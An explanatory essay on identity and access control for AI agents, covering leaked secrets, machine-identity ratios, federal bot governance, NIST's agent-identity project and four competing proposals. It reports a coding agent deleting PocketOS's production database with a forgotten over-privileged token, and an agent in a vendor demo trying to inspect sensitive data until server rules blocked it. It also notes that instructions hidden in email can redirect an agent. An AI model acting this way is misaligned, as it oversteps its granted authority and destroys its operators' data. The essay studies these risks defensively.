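Some evidence about individual machines comes from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that collected secrets from the computers it infected. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 machines and counted 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines were servers that build software automatically, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop. But they suggest that deleting a key from one file does little to keep it from an agent that can search the whole disk.

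### Do coding agents leak more secrets?

GitGuardian identified commits made with Claude Code by the line that names Claude as a co-author, so it missed any from which a developer had removed the line. Over the whole of 2025, 3.2% of the commits it identified leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But Claude Code's monthly rate fell from a peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, to 13 by December, the same as the human rate.

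The yearly and monthly figures don't fit together. Claude Code's share of all commits was 0.4%, or roughly 7.8 million, and 2.16 million of those came in December. Even if every other month had been as bad as August, the average for the year would be:

(2.16 × 13 + 5.6 × 31) / 7.76 ≈ 26 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 2.6%

That is well short of 3.2%. GitGuardian may have counted secrets differently in the two calculations, but it doesn't explain the difference.

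The comparison also doesn't show that the agent caused the extra leaks. From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as other commits, so each had more places where a secret could appear. Its early users may also have been starting new projects, which need new keys. GitGuardian links the later improvement to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, but by the end of the year Claude Code's commits had also become about as short as other commits. GitGuardian points out that developers decide what to publish, whichever tool wrote it.

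A clearer risk comes from the files that connect agents to other systems. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to reach outside tools, and a configuration file tells the agent's software where to find those tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 of them worked. Some official setup guides show users how to put a key directly in the file. A person who follows such a guide and then publishes the project leaks the key, even if a model played no part in it.

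### How many machine identities are there?

Security companies often express the scale of the problem as a ratio of machine identities to people. GitGuardian puts it at 100 to 1. In 2025, CyberArk reported 82 to 1 and Entro Security reported 144 to 1. All three companies sell tools for managing these identities. CyberArk's figure comes from estimates by the security managers it surveyed, while Entro's comes from its own customers' systems. GitGuardian's article gives no count to support its figure.

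None of these ratios need be wrong, because "identity" can mean several things. The mail-order company could truthfully report any of the following:

| What the company counts as a machine identity | Number | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Service accounts | 120 | 0.6 |
| Service accounts, keys and access tokens | 2,000 | 10 |
| All of these, plus certificates and every short-lived cloud program in a month | 20,000 | 100 |

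The number of humans also depends on whether you count people or their accounts. If each of the 200 employees has one account in each of ten applications, there are 2,000 human accounts, and the last ratio drops from 100 to 10.

A high ratio does not reliably indicate danger. A company that replaces one permanent key with a new token every hour will issue 8,760 tokens a year. Counting them all raises its ratio, even though a stolen token works for at most an hour. The number of working credentials with no current owner would be more useful, but vendors rarely publish it. The closest figure in GitGuardian's report comes from customers of its identity-management product. Of the problems the product flagged, 60.4% were secrets that should have been replaced long before.

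### People who log in as programs

Accounts for people and accounts for programs were not kept fully separate even before agents arrived. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, published a list of the ten main risks of non-human identities for 2025. NHI Mgmt Group's *The OWASP Non-Human Identity (NHI) Top-10 Risks* (2025) lists "improper offboarding" first, the failure that left ship_sync open, and leaked secrets second. Excessive privileges are fifth and long-lived secrets seventh. The tenth is "human use of NHIs", in which people do manual work through an account meant for software.

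People often do this because it is quicker. If Maria needs to repair a table at night and her own account lacks the permission, she can request it and wait, or she can log in as db_maint and finish in two minutes. The log then records the work under a program's name. An investigator who trusts that name will attribute Maria's action to a program, which is the opposite of the mistake they would make if an agent had worked under her login. easy4hub (2025), a blog that summarises the list, mentions misuse of privileges and trouble with accountability as the consequences.

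OWASP ranks risks by how easily an attacker can exploit them, how much harm they do, how common they are and how hard they are to detect, according to The Hacker News (2025). Human use may have come last partly because it is fairly easy to detect. A service account normally logs in from the same server on a schedule, so a login from a laptop at an odd hour stands out. That clue is weaker when an agent uses the account, because its commands are as irregular as a person's. The order also reflects the judgement of the list's contributors, who came from leading security companies, including the identity-security firm Astrix, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

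According to Resilient Cyber's review of the list, one of the breaches OWASP cites happened at Okta in 2023. Intruders got into Okta's customer support system through a service account and reached files belonging to 134 customers. Okta found that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and that the service account's username and password had been saved to that profile. Okta thought the password most likely leaked through a compromise of the employee's Google account or personal device. Browsers offer to save a password when somebody types it into a login page, so it seems likely that a person had been using the account by hand.

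PCI DSS, the payment card standard, addresses the same habit by setting conditions on interactive login to system accounts. Since 31 March 2025 it has also forbidden businesses to write these accounts' passwords into scripts, configuration files or their own code, but only if people can log in to the accounts. If administrators block interactive login to ship_sync, this rule allows its password to stay in the configuration file, where an agent can read and use it.

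Okta observes that companies also turn user accounts in cloud services, originally meant for people, into service accounts. A developer may do this because the cloud service offers no other kind of account, or because a user account is quicker to get.

### The government's software robots

In the late 2010s, several years before today's AI agents, US federal agencies began to use robotic process automation, in which software robots, or bots, do office work through the same screens as staff. A bot might sign in to an application, copy figures into a form and send an email. Because the applications were designed for human users, bots often needed an employee's credentials, as MeriTalk reported in 2019.

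In May 2019 Vought (2019), acting director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued memorandum M-19-17, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management*. It required agencies to make the digital identities of devices, bots and artificial intelligence "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed", and to be able to revoke and destroy a bot's credentials. It used a single definition of identity for people, devices and automated technology.

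The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the government, then worked with a council of federal security officers on practical, nonbinding guidance, the *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021). The playbook defines a digital worker as software that does a task much as a human user would and makes some decisions autonomously. Each digital worker with its own identity gets a sponsor, who must be a federal employee and is responsible for its compliance, and a custodian, who runs it day to day and changes its passwords. Both must renew their acceptance of responsibility every year, or every six months for the riskiest systems.

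The playbook also makes these workers recognisable by name. In its example, a hospital's diagnostic program has the first name "Diagnosis" and the last name "DW01". The playbook favours individual user accounts over service accounts because a digital worker on a service account is harder to tell apart from other software. Microsoft later introduced a similar solution, called agent users.

Not every digital worker needs an identity, however. An agency scores each one on six factors, and a total of 35 or less counts as low impact, for which the agency may skip the identity and the sponsor. Tom's coding agent isn't a federal system, but the scoring shows how awkward the threshold would be for an agent like it:

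| Factor | Tom approves each action | Tom has turned the prompts off |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 0 | 10 |
| Data (internal, nothing personal) | 5 | 5 |
| Network (internal and internet) | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of its output (internal, not critical) | 5 | 5 |
| Account (standard) | 10 | 10 |
| Acts on its own conclusions | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 50 |

The agent needs no identity while the prompts are on, but Tom can turn them off with one keystroke, and then it needs an identity, a sponsor, a custodian and a code review. GSA asks agencies to reassess a digital worker whenever its code changes, but turning off the prompts doesn't change the code. It would be sensible to score an agent by the riskiest mode its user can select.

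The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) checked GSA's own bot programme against the agency's internal security policy, which was separate from the playbook. By December 2022 GSA had 119 active bots and had retired 24. The policy called for automatic alerts if a bot handled more data than it should, but nobody built them. Custodians were supposed to review the bots' logs every week but had never received access to them. The programme had also skipped the annual review of each bot.

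Managers told the auditors that many of these requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a new policy that left out all three.

The auditors then sampled 20 active bots and read the security plans of the 16 systems those bots used. Seven plans didn't mention bots, and ten failed to list and authorise access by non-human accounts. GSA responded by changing the requirement to update the plans into a suggestion, but later agreed to restore the requirement. The 16 systems were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for other systems.

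The retired bots were much like ship_sync. Of their 56 custodians, 55 kept their access for longer than the 14 days that the auditors took as the limit. Seven custodians could still use one bot that handled personal data, such as social security numbers, almost ten months after its retirement. The programme's director said that when the programme began, nobody had thought about how to retire bots. GSA disputed parts of the findings, arguing that the policy required only a notification within 14 days and that disabling a retired bot reduced the risk from leftover access. It also said its controls made it technically impossible for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. Even so, it accepted all seven recommendations, four of which were still open in April 2026.

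This was a favourable case for managing software like staff because the bots followed fixed steps, there were few enough to list on a couple of pages, and each had a named custodian. A company that uses agents doesn't start with these advantages and would have to create them.

### The token at PocketOS

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a forgotten token. Abdelwahab confirms the main facts and describes the token as long-lived in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the blog of Railway, the hosting provider. The post does not name the customer, but Tom's Hardware identified it as PocketOS.

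The founder, Jer Crane, said that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. In a statement quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, he said that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete production volumes, and that his company would never have stored the token if it had known. Railway largely concedes this. Abdelwahab said that the token could access everything in the customer's account, and that a narrower kind was available but the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to choose.

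Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace (a team's area) or project, and a project token can be restricted to one environment, such as staging. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production database, but PocketOS wanted to manage domains for its live services, which presumably required a token that worked in production. As Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. Only OAuth, which Railway intended for outside applications, let a user grant specific permissions.

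Railway's safeguards also distinguished between people and programs. A person who deleted a volume in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command through the API, the interface for software, Railway deleted the volume at once. This suited automated scripts, whose authors had decided in advance what to delete. An agent decides as it goes, as a person does, but its command went through the API, so the deletion had no 48-hour undo period.

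Another customer had run into the difference between API and dashboard deletion eleven days earlier. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard. Both points were in the documentation. After the PocketOS case became public, Railway changed the API so that every deletion can now be undone for 48 hours.

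PocketOS got all its data back, according to Railway, which keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster. Early reports that data was lost and that the most recent backup was three months old were therefore too pessimistic, though the outage did happen.

The agent's reasons are less certain than its actions. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* emphasizes the explanation the agent gave afterwards, and Futurism cautioned that this emphasis makes Crane's account less reliable. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer from the text in its context. That answer may be right, but the request in Railway's log and the agent's transcript from before the deletion are better evidence.

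At least three of OWASP's ten risks were present before the agent started: a token with too many privileges, a token that didn't expire, and poor separation between staging and production. Like the unused permissions in the Cost Explorer case, the token might have done no harm for years if no agent had tried it.

### Agents that come and go

Agents also increase the number of identities. If each of 200 employees starts five agents a day and the company gives every agent its own identity, it will create 250,000 identities in a working year, or 1,250 per employee. A yearly review like the one GSA recommends would be useless for an agent that finished its work in ten minutes. The company has to register agents automatically, record the person who starts each one as its owner, and make the identity expire unless somebody renews it. Under that rule, ship_sync would have expired some time after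 Priya changed teams.

Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) argues that companies which give an agent a service account and a shared key are recreating an old problem. Okta sells an alternative, which it demonstrated on a production server in its own lab. A security analyst logged in with a second factor and asked an agent to investigate the server. The login system issued a token that identified both the analyst and the agent, then a short-lived certificate for the connection. It also created an account on the server for that session and removed it afterwards. Getting from the analyst's browser to the server took 37 seconds, so speed is a weak reason to use a permanent key.

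The demonstration also tested whether the agent would stay within its task. The model refused to read the server's file of password hashes. After a few attempts, it agreed to examine a program's memory map, which sounds like normal investigative work, but the server's own rules blocked the command. Although this was a single vendor's demonstration, it supports enforcing limits outside the model.

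Even with temporary access, an agent's registration outlasts each session and still needs an owner, and old keys keep working until somebody finds and revokes them. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid, recommends listing each agent's owner and purpose, its tools, its credentials, what those credentials allow, and what the agent does in practice. For PocketOS, an inventory of the credentials the agent was meant to use would have missed the one that mattered. The company would have had to search its disks for every key the agent could reach.

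Keys can leak even when a company stores them where its hosting provider recommends. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway's systems and decrypted some customers' stored variables, which often hold keys. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, put the number of affected workspaces at up to about 100,000, or 1.85% of the total. The attackers used stolen keys for about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Customers with permanent keys had to find every program that used them. They would have had little to replace if their keys had expired within the hour.

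## Can access control keep two categories, human and non-human?

Some access controls, such as keys that expire within an hour, limit damage whether the user is a person, a script or an AI agent. Others suit only human or only non-human users, so companies still sort accounts into these two categories and choose controls accordingly. Some engineers and standards writers now argue that AI agents have made this sorting unworkable.

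### The argument against two categories

The argument has four premises:

1. The controls a company needs depend on whether the actor is a person or a program.
2. Each action has one actor.
3. A system can tell which kind of actor it is dealing with when it decides whether to allow the action.
4. With capable AI agents, many actions have more than one actor, or an actor whose kind the system can't tell.

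If the sorting into human and non-human relies on the first three and agents break two of them, a company that uses it to choose controls will often choose the wrong ones. Each premise faces a serious objection.

Many access controls apply the same rule to people and programs. PostgreSQL, for example, lets a table's owner drop it, whether the owner is Maria or a backup program. Even the controls that seem to be about people depend on narrower facts. A code sent to a phone requires someone who can pick up the phone, and a warning deters only someone who could lose their job. A company could check those facts directly without asking whether the actor is human. The two categories were a useful shortcut only because the facts used to occur together. People were unpredictable, slow and afraid of dismissal, and programs were none of these. An AI agent is about as unpredictable as a person and as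 fast as a program, so neither set of controls fits it.

A company could keep the idea of a single actor by defining the actor as whichever process sent the command and everyone else as only a contributor. An investigator could apply this definition to every case, but it would leave out much of what a company wants to know. For example, the agent would be the actor both for a command that Tom approved and for one that ran while he slept. The definition also doesn't settle whose permissions apply when an agent acts for several principals within one task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes.

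As for recognising the kind of actor, a company doesn't need a detector if it issues credentials properly. It can give every agent its own credential, keep staff credentials away from agents, and read the kind of actor from the account. This is the best defence of the two categories, but it requires almost perfect compliance. Suppose, as before, that Maria types 80 commands a day and her agents run 1,920. The company moves 95% of the agents' commands to the agents' own accounts, and 5% still use her login:

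agents' commands under Maria's login = 1,920 × 0.05 = 96

Maria's share of the entries in her name = 80 / (80 + 96) ≈ 45%

Agents would still produce most of the entries in her name. For 99% of those entries to be hers, the company could allow only about one in 2,400 of the agents' commands to run under her login.

Credentials help even less with agents that belong to customers. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, warns that although some agents sign their traffic, others work in the customer's ordinary browser or app, where a service may be unable to tell them from the customer. NIST acknowledges the same problem when consumers give agents their passwords.

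A sceptic can still argue that agents create no new problem, because scripts, shared passwords and malicious software already put commands in the log that the named person did not choose. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, made a similar argument in comments to NIST, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. It called agentic AI an evolution of AI, not a new paradigm, and asked NIST to build on existing standards. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards bodies have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades.

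The history is accurate, but companies could treat those exceptions as breaches of the rules. An agent using a staff login is often a product the company bought, working as designed. An assumption can be useful despite rare exceptions, but not if it fails for most of the entries in a log.

The argument is therefore a valid criticism of companies that let agents use staff logins and still treat those logins as human. It does not show that anyone needs a new category, because a company could instead enforce separate accounts for agents strictly enough to make the old assumptions true again.

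### A real difference that a server may not see

People who debate the two categories often confuse whether people and agents differ with whether a system should base access on that difference.

People and AI agents clearly differ. Tom can sign a contract, lose his job, and remember in December what the accountants told him in June. His company can copy his agent, restore it to an earlier state, and run it a hundred times on the same task. These differences would exist even if no server could tell their commands apart.

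A good basis for granting access must also be something the system can check before the action and an impostor would find hard to fake, and it should relate to the harm the action could cause. The kind of actor, human or non-human, often fails the first two conditions, as the calculation about Maria's login suggests. It is more relevant to harm, since agents are more likely to try permissions that people leave unused, but the action itself usually matters more. For example, an intern and an agent can do equal damage if they have permission to delete a production database.

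Railway had offered its 48-hour undo period only for deletions made in the dashboard. In effect, it chose the safeguard by guessing from a command's route whether the actor was human or non-human. After the PocketOS deletion, the company extended the undo period to every deletion, whoever or whatever requested it, rather than trying to improve the guess.

Confusing the two questions leads to two bad arguments. One is that the difference doesn't matter because a server can't detect it, which would make it pointless to ask afterwards whether Maria chose a command. The other is that access rules should depend on the difference because it is obvious. Identity has a narrower use than that. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer for agents will show a service who is making a request but not whether to allow it.

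Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify AI agents, and what identifying them means for the people they act for. A company has several reasons, and each requires different information. It needs the agent's name, but not the user's, to block a faulty agent. It needs a person's name to discipline that person, and may need neither name to refuse a dangerous deletion.

### Four proposals

**The most popular proposal is to keep both categories and give every agent its own non-human identity.** It is probably popular because companies can carry it out with software they already own. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) has a section on agents as "first-class identities", meaning that each agent gets its own entry in the company's records instead of borrowing someone else's. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026)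 reports that when a separate NIST centre asked for advice on securing agents, Okta, the communications company Twilio and others supported distinct identities with verifiable credentials, limited permissions and fast revocation. The respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

*Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), by the company SpruceID, separates an agent's identity, which lasts, from its capabilities, which a company grants for one task or session. The identity records which organisation owns the agent, what hardware and software it runs on, and a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. An investigator can then follow one agent through many tasks, even though its permissions change with each one.

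A separate account is not enough if the company treats it like any other service account. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent that a hurried team puts on an existing service account with broad permissions. The agent places orders without competitive bidding, renews contracts at outdated prices and changes suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data. The account's permissions allow all of this, and the account has no named sponsor whom the auditors can ask. Bradshaw wants each agent to have a sponsor, a bounded mandate and a declared level of autonomy. The invented case combines faults that auditors found in the federal government's software robots and that investigators found at PocketOS.

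**Add a third category for agents.** AEGIS (2026), which publishes its own specification for managing agents' access, told NIST that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from humans and service accounts. On this view an agent's identity lasts but its intentions change from task to task, and accountability rests with whoever delegated the task. Existing rules either give an agent so much access that it is dangerous or so little that it is useless. AEGIS would add the purpose of an action to the decision:

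decision = f(identity, action, intent context)

A clean-up agent could then drop a table when its task is to free disk space, but not when its task is to answer a question about sales. However, the intent is hard to determine. If the agent states its own purpose, instructions hidden in an email could change both the statement and the behaviour. If the system infers the purpose from what the user typed, the instruction may not make clear what the user agreed to, as happened when Anthropic's classifier had to interpret "clean up the PR".

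Adding a third category for AI agents would also require a definition that separates agents from other programs. For example, a script that asks a language model to sort each incoming email into one of five folders uses AI but always follows the same steps, so it could count as either, depending on the definition. Developers would have a reason to describe their software as whichever kind faced the less strict rules.

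PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants a kind of digital birth certificate for agents, as well as for people and devices. The government does not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, though Cossa's office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. His proposal is weaker support for a third category than it first appears, because he asked for a common identity system, which could list people, devices and agents separately without applying different access rules to each.

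**Compound principals could replace the two categories.** Okta argues that the principal is now "a (human, agent) pair" and that both identities belong in the record. In its demonstration, a single log field showed the team that owned the agent, the policy the agent ran under and the person who authorised it. The 1993 logic of "this agent for this user" can already express such a pair.

Pairs are manageable, but a company that wants to name everyone involved will soon have larger groups. If ten colleagues share an agent and any combination of them may have contributed to a request, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible groups. No administrator will write rules for each one, so the system has to calculate a group's rights from its members' rights. Naming everyone also reduces privacy. If a supplier's website receives "purchasing agent for Maria", the supplier learns which employee is shopping,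 though it may only need to know that the company will pay.

**Decide by the authority for each transaction, whatever the actor.** Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a system for payments that applies the same authority checks to a finance director, a committee and an AI agent. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system. It works roughly as follows:

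1. The system identifies the party making the request and consults the organisation's current record of who may do what.
2. It computes a hash of the exact transaction, including the payee, the amount and the destination, so that any change produces a different hash.
3. It sets aside the amount against the relevant budget.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for that transaction only, and the payment system uses it up when the money moves.

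Setting the money aside prevents a fault that has nothing to do with AI. If a budget has $10,000 left and two requests for $6,000 arrive at the same moment, the system may check the balance for both before either amount is spent. Both requests then pass, and the company spends $12,000. Blackburn and colleagues also mention a director whose authority the company has since changed, and a payment file that differs from what two managers approved on screen. In each case a real person uses a genuine credential, so checking whether the actor is human would not reveal the problem.

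Their system still has to distinguish people from programs, but it now does so at a few steps in the procedure rather than in the account. An agent, unlike a person, must be registered and have a verified cryptographic key, and it can hold only the authority that a person or an organisation has granted it. The agent can make payments within that authority without asking anyone. If the payee is new or the sum is larger, a person must approve the exact transaction with a biometric check, such as a face scan.

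This approach suits payments because a payment has a short list of fields that a person can read, which many of a coding agent's commands lack. Project Navi's response to NIST proposed something comparable for software development. An untrusted agent would have no powers of its own, and a separate, hardened program would grant it powers for short periods, though somebody would still have to decide which powers to offer.

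The four proposals conflict less than their supporters suggest. Okta backs both distinct identities and human–agent pairs without contradiction. A company has to decide what to enter in its register of accounts, whose names a request should carry, and what to check before allowing the request. The first two proposals concern the register, compound principals concern the request, and authority for each transaction concerns the check.

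### NIST's project

The main official attempt to settle these questions comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working examples of security standards with commercial products. In a February 2026 concept paper, the center aimed to identify agents so that access systems can "distinguish between agent and human identities" and manage actions ranging from those a person approves to fully autonomous ones.

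That aim keeps the two categories, but many of NIST's questions to the public are about connecting them. NIST asked how to bind an agent's identity to a human identity when a person must authorise an action, how to handle delegation, and how to trace an agent's action back to a human authorisation strongly enough for non-repudiation. It also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. Another question was about combined data, where a user might be allowed to see each of five files but not the conclusion an agent draws from all five.

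NIST limited the project to agents inside organisations, where a company has some control over both the agents and the systems they use. It excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, though it may turn to public-facing agents later. Starting inside organisations is sensible, but that is also where agents are easiest to tell from people. Success there would not help the services that Loosemore advises, because their customers bring their own agents.

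The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors. In its response, SpruceID answered "both" to the question about fixed or temporary identities. It also suggested that NIST build a demonstration comparing ordinary OAuth delegation with credentials that carry specific capabilities, which would provide evidence that the debate mostly lacks.

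NIST has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). The centre has replaced fixed comment periods with rolling feedback. NIST's August post, which draws on the comments, reports that companies and identity vendors agree with its advice to give each agent its own identity, bound to the user or system that operates it. This advice matches the first of the four proposals and includes much of the third.

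The agreement is about identity, which several readers who replied to the post thought was the easier half of the problem. David Forbes, of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies, argued that after a system has identified an agent and given it access, it must still establish the agent's authority for each consequential action. Another reader observed that an agent can change tools or hand work to another agent after it gets permission, so every authorisation can be valid even though nobody authorised the result. NIST's second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. In November the demonstration was still only planned, and NIST intends to produce a practice guide from it later.

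### Eight cases

The cases below show how each proposal would work on its own, assuming the company has carried it out properly. Under the first two proposals, for example, that means no agent uses a staff login.

| Case | Own non-human identity | Third category | Compound principal | Authority per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria accepts her editor's autocompletion of a command and runs it | Names Maria, correctly | Names Maria, correctly | Names Maria; adding the editor says little | Checks the command as usual |
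| Tom approves a command, and his agent runs it | Names the agent, with Tom as owner | The same, under rules for agents | Names the agent for Tom | Valid if Tom approved this exact command |
| Maria's agent works overnight | Names the agent, with Maria as owner | The same, under rules for agents | Names the agent for Maria | Stops anything outside what she granted |
| Tom runs a script that an agent wrote | Names Tom, who may not have read it | Names Tom, who may not have read it | Names both, if the script has a label | Checks each sensitive command in it |
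| A nightly job that an agent created | Treats it as a program; owner may be unclear | Program or agent, depending on the definition | Names the job, the agent and Maria | Stops when the authority behind it ends |
| Maria logs in as db_maint | Treats her as a program, wrongly | Treats her as a program, wrongly | Names only db_maint, unless she must log in first | Limits her action but may not name her |
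| An agent with its own mailbox acts on Tom's email | Names the agent but not Tom | The same, but keeps it out of rules for all users | Names both, if Tom delegated the task | Refuses if Tom has no authority to grant |
| A thief uses a stolen token | Names the token's owner | Names the token's owner | Names several parties, none of them the thief | Allows at most the transaction it covers |

A command Tom approved and an overnight run look the same under the first three proposals. The label "Agent for Tom" is accurate in both cases but does not show whether he saw the command. Only a record of his approval, tied to the exact operation, distinguishes the two, and even that is weak evidence if he approves everything.

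Autocompletion makes it harder to name every party involved in a command. A language model chose part of Maria's command, but she saw the whole line before she ran it. A workable rule would be to name any party that could still choose or change the command after the person last saw it. That rule leaves out Maria's editor and includes the overnight agent. It also includes Tom's agent if he approved one line that starts a script he never opened.

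The nightly job shows how agents blur the line between agents and ordinary programs. Once the agent has written it, the job repeats the same steps every night without a language model. The controls for programs suit it, provided it has an owner. But if the company follows the advice to let agents' identities expire, the job will either stop working or need a permanent account, which the agent will have to request. A company should require a person to accept ownership at that point, or it will collect more accounts like ship_sync.

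No proposal deals well with Maria's use of db_maint. A rule about agents cannot help when a person is using a program's account, and a check on each transaction may show only that db_maint had the authority. The remedy, which predates all the proposals, is to block people from logging in to such accounts or to make them log in under their own name first.

A compound principal can make token theft worse, because a record with three names looks more convincing than a record with one. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Tokens that work only for the holder of a matching key would help under any of the proposals, unless the thief has taken over the machine that holds the key.

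Authority per transaction comes out best in the table partly because the hardest work, writing down what Maria's grant covers, happens beforehand. If the grant covers "unused tables", the system will let the agent drop orders_old. The alternative is to ask her to approve each sensitive action. If 1% of her agents' 1,920 daily commands needed her to approve the exact command, she would get about 19 requests a day and could read them. At 10% she would get 192 and would probably stop reading them. The method suits the few operations that nobody can undo, and one of the other proposals has to cover the rest.

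### Where only a person will do

Some rules can apply only to people, whatever a company decides about accounts. Discipline is the clearest case, since a manager can warn or dismiss an employee but can only switch off the employee's agent. Every agent therefore needs a person who is accountable for it, even if that person's name never appears in the agent's requests.

Only some signatures require a human. Under American law, two programs can form a contract with no human involved, so a company doesn't need a human signature to bind itself. The party being bound must be a legal person, a category that includes companies as well as humans. SpruceID's chain of delegation ends with "an organization or a human" for the same reason. Other signatures exist to make an individual answerable. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American listed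 company to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An agent could draft the report and even operate the signing software, but the threat of prison would not deter it.

The most important case for access control is the final approval of a dangerous action. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that several organisations are building human approval layers because of the gap between identity and authority. They include the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, and iProov, which sells face verification. Under SpruceID's approach, an agent that needs more permissions would ask either a human approver or another agent that a human has authorised to judge such requests. This would interrupt people less often, but an approving agent built on the same model as the requesting agent may miss the same faults.

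If only final approval is reserved for people, the system doesn't have to work out who or what sent each of the 2,000 commands under Maria's name. It can treat all of them as possibly an agent's, apply limits that would be safe for an agent, and require evidence of a person only for the handful that could do lasting harm. For most requests inside a company, it is enough to know whether the requester has permission, although the Better Identity Coalition, another group whose comments the Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarised, wants services to tell human users, authorised agents and malicious bots apart. Before dropping a production table, the company can require Maria to see the table's name and confirm on a separate device that she wants it deleted. A touch or a face scan can't prove that she read the name, but the company is right to require evidence that a person was there instead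 of assuming it from a staff login.
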